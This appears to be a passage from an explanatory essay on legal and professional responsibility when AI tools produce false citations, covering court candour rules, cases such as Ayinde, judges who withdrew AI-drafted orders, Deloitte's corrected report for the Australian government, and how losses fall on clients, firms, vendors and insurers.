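Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states follow closely, requires a lawyer to correct a false statement of material fact or law she has made to a court. She must also disclose a binding decision that goes directly against her client if she knows of it and the other side has not mentioned it. If the shop owner's lawyer files her brief and then learns of the state supreme court's decision rejecting the same argument, she has to tell the judge, even though the decision may end the case. This duty overrides client confidentiality and lasts until the proceeding is over. Will adds that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to a paralegal or an AI program.

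English solicitors must not mislead the court and must draw its attention to relevant cases and statutes. In *Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a barrister representing a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, the man's solicitors, a law centre, replied that the errors were minor and easily explained, but did not explain them. Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. The barrister denied using AI, so the case shows that a dismissive reply can lead to a costs order whatever caused the error.

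### Judges who withdrew their own orders

Judges made the same kinds of mistake in 2025. On 30 June Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers wrote to him on 22 July that his opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and attributed false quotations to them. He withdrew it the next day. By then lawyers in a separate shareholder suit had brought the opinion to the court's attention, so withdrawing it from one case was not enough to stop the error from spreading.

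Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order on 20 July that paused parts of a state law on diversity programmes in schools. It named people who were not parties, misquoted the law and relied on statements from witnesses who do not appear in the record. Wingate replaced the order and removed the original from the public docket. When the state asked for an explanation, he attributed the problems to clerical errors.

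Both judges gave a fuller account in October, after Senator Charles Grassley wrote to them. An intern for Neals had used ChatGPT, and a clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity. In each case staff had put a draft on the docket before the usual review. Wingate now has a second person review every draft and attaches printed copies of the cited cases. Neither judge faced a court that could order him to show cause, and the public learned what had gone wrong three months late. Wingate also removed the original order, which made it harder for others to see what had changed. A correction should leave the faulty version on file, clearly marked as withdrawn.

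### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Consultants, unlike lawyers, have no general duty of candour, so the client and outside readers have to press for a correction. In July 2025 an Australian government department published a Deloitte report, which cost about A$440,000, on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent academic works and quoted words that a federal judge never wrote.

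In October, the department posted a corrected version that disclosed Deloitte's use of a language model, GPT-4o, and removed the false quotation and more than a dozen references. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed.

The new references did not persuade Rudge. In several places Deloitte had replaced a single invented source with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had never rested on any particular evidence. If he is right, Deloitte chose sources to fit conclusions it had already written. That resembles the Delaware brief, although Deloitte's new sources may support its claims. To find out, someone would have to read each source and ask whether Deloitte would have reached the same conclusion from it.

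### Who bears the loss

The client bears the loss first, and she may never recover all of it. Suppose one of the four clients asked about damage that was 23 months old, and the firm discovers its error three months later. Her claim is now out of time because she relied on the answer. In most US states, she can recover the lost claim's value from the firm if she proves that she would probably have won against the builder. English courts usually award a share of the claim's value equal to her chance of success.

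| Chance of winning a claim worth 80,000 | Usual US approach | English approach |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80,000 | 56,000 |
| 40% | 0 | 32,000 |

If the damage had been 25 months old when she asked, the wrong answer would not have harmed her, because the two-year period would already have ended.

A client can also lose when a court punishes the lawyer. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes "case-terminating" sanctions over false citations and a later order that the lawyer pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the citations. In the *Ader* case in New York, defence counsel first denied using unvetted AI and later admitted it. The American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the court ordered both the clients and their lawyers to pay the other side's costs.

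The vendor usually bears the smallest share of the loss. Contracts for legal software commonly make the customer responsible for checking the output and cap the vendor's liability at something like a year's fees. A firm that pays 6,000 a year could recover at most 6,000 of an 80,000 loss. Courts have not shifted sanctions to vendors either. *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a lawyer paid the sanction for eight invented citations that came from a leading legal research tool. Refusing to use AI may also be risky, since a British legal taskforce has warned of liability for that, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

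Most of a large loss therefore falls on the firm and its insurer. Professional liability policies normally cover negligent advice above a deductible, whether or not AI helped to write it, but they usually exclude fines and sanctions. Since January 2026, standard clauses have let US insurers exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies, but those policies seldom cover bad legal advice anyway. A clause that the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted in 2025 is a bigger threat to professional firms, because it excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI and is meant for professional liability policies, among others. A law firm whose policy contained it could have no cover for a claim over the shop owner's deadline. In England, the minimum terms for solicitors' insurance allow only a fixed list of exclusions, so an insurer cannot simply add one for AI.

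If a lawyer waits for the client to complain before reporting an error to the firm's insurer, the policy year may be over and the insurer may refuse to pay. Most malpractice policies cover claims that the firm reports during the policy year, and they let or require it to report a known error before anyone has claimed. Many also forbid the firm to admit liability without the insurer's consent. The lawyer can still tell her client what the answer got wrong and which deadline has passed, and recommend independent advice, while leaving compensation until the insurer has replied.
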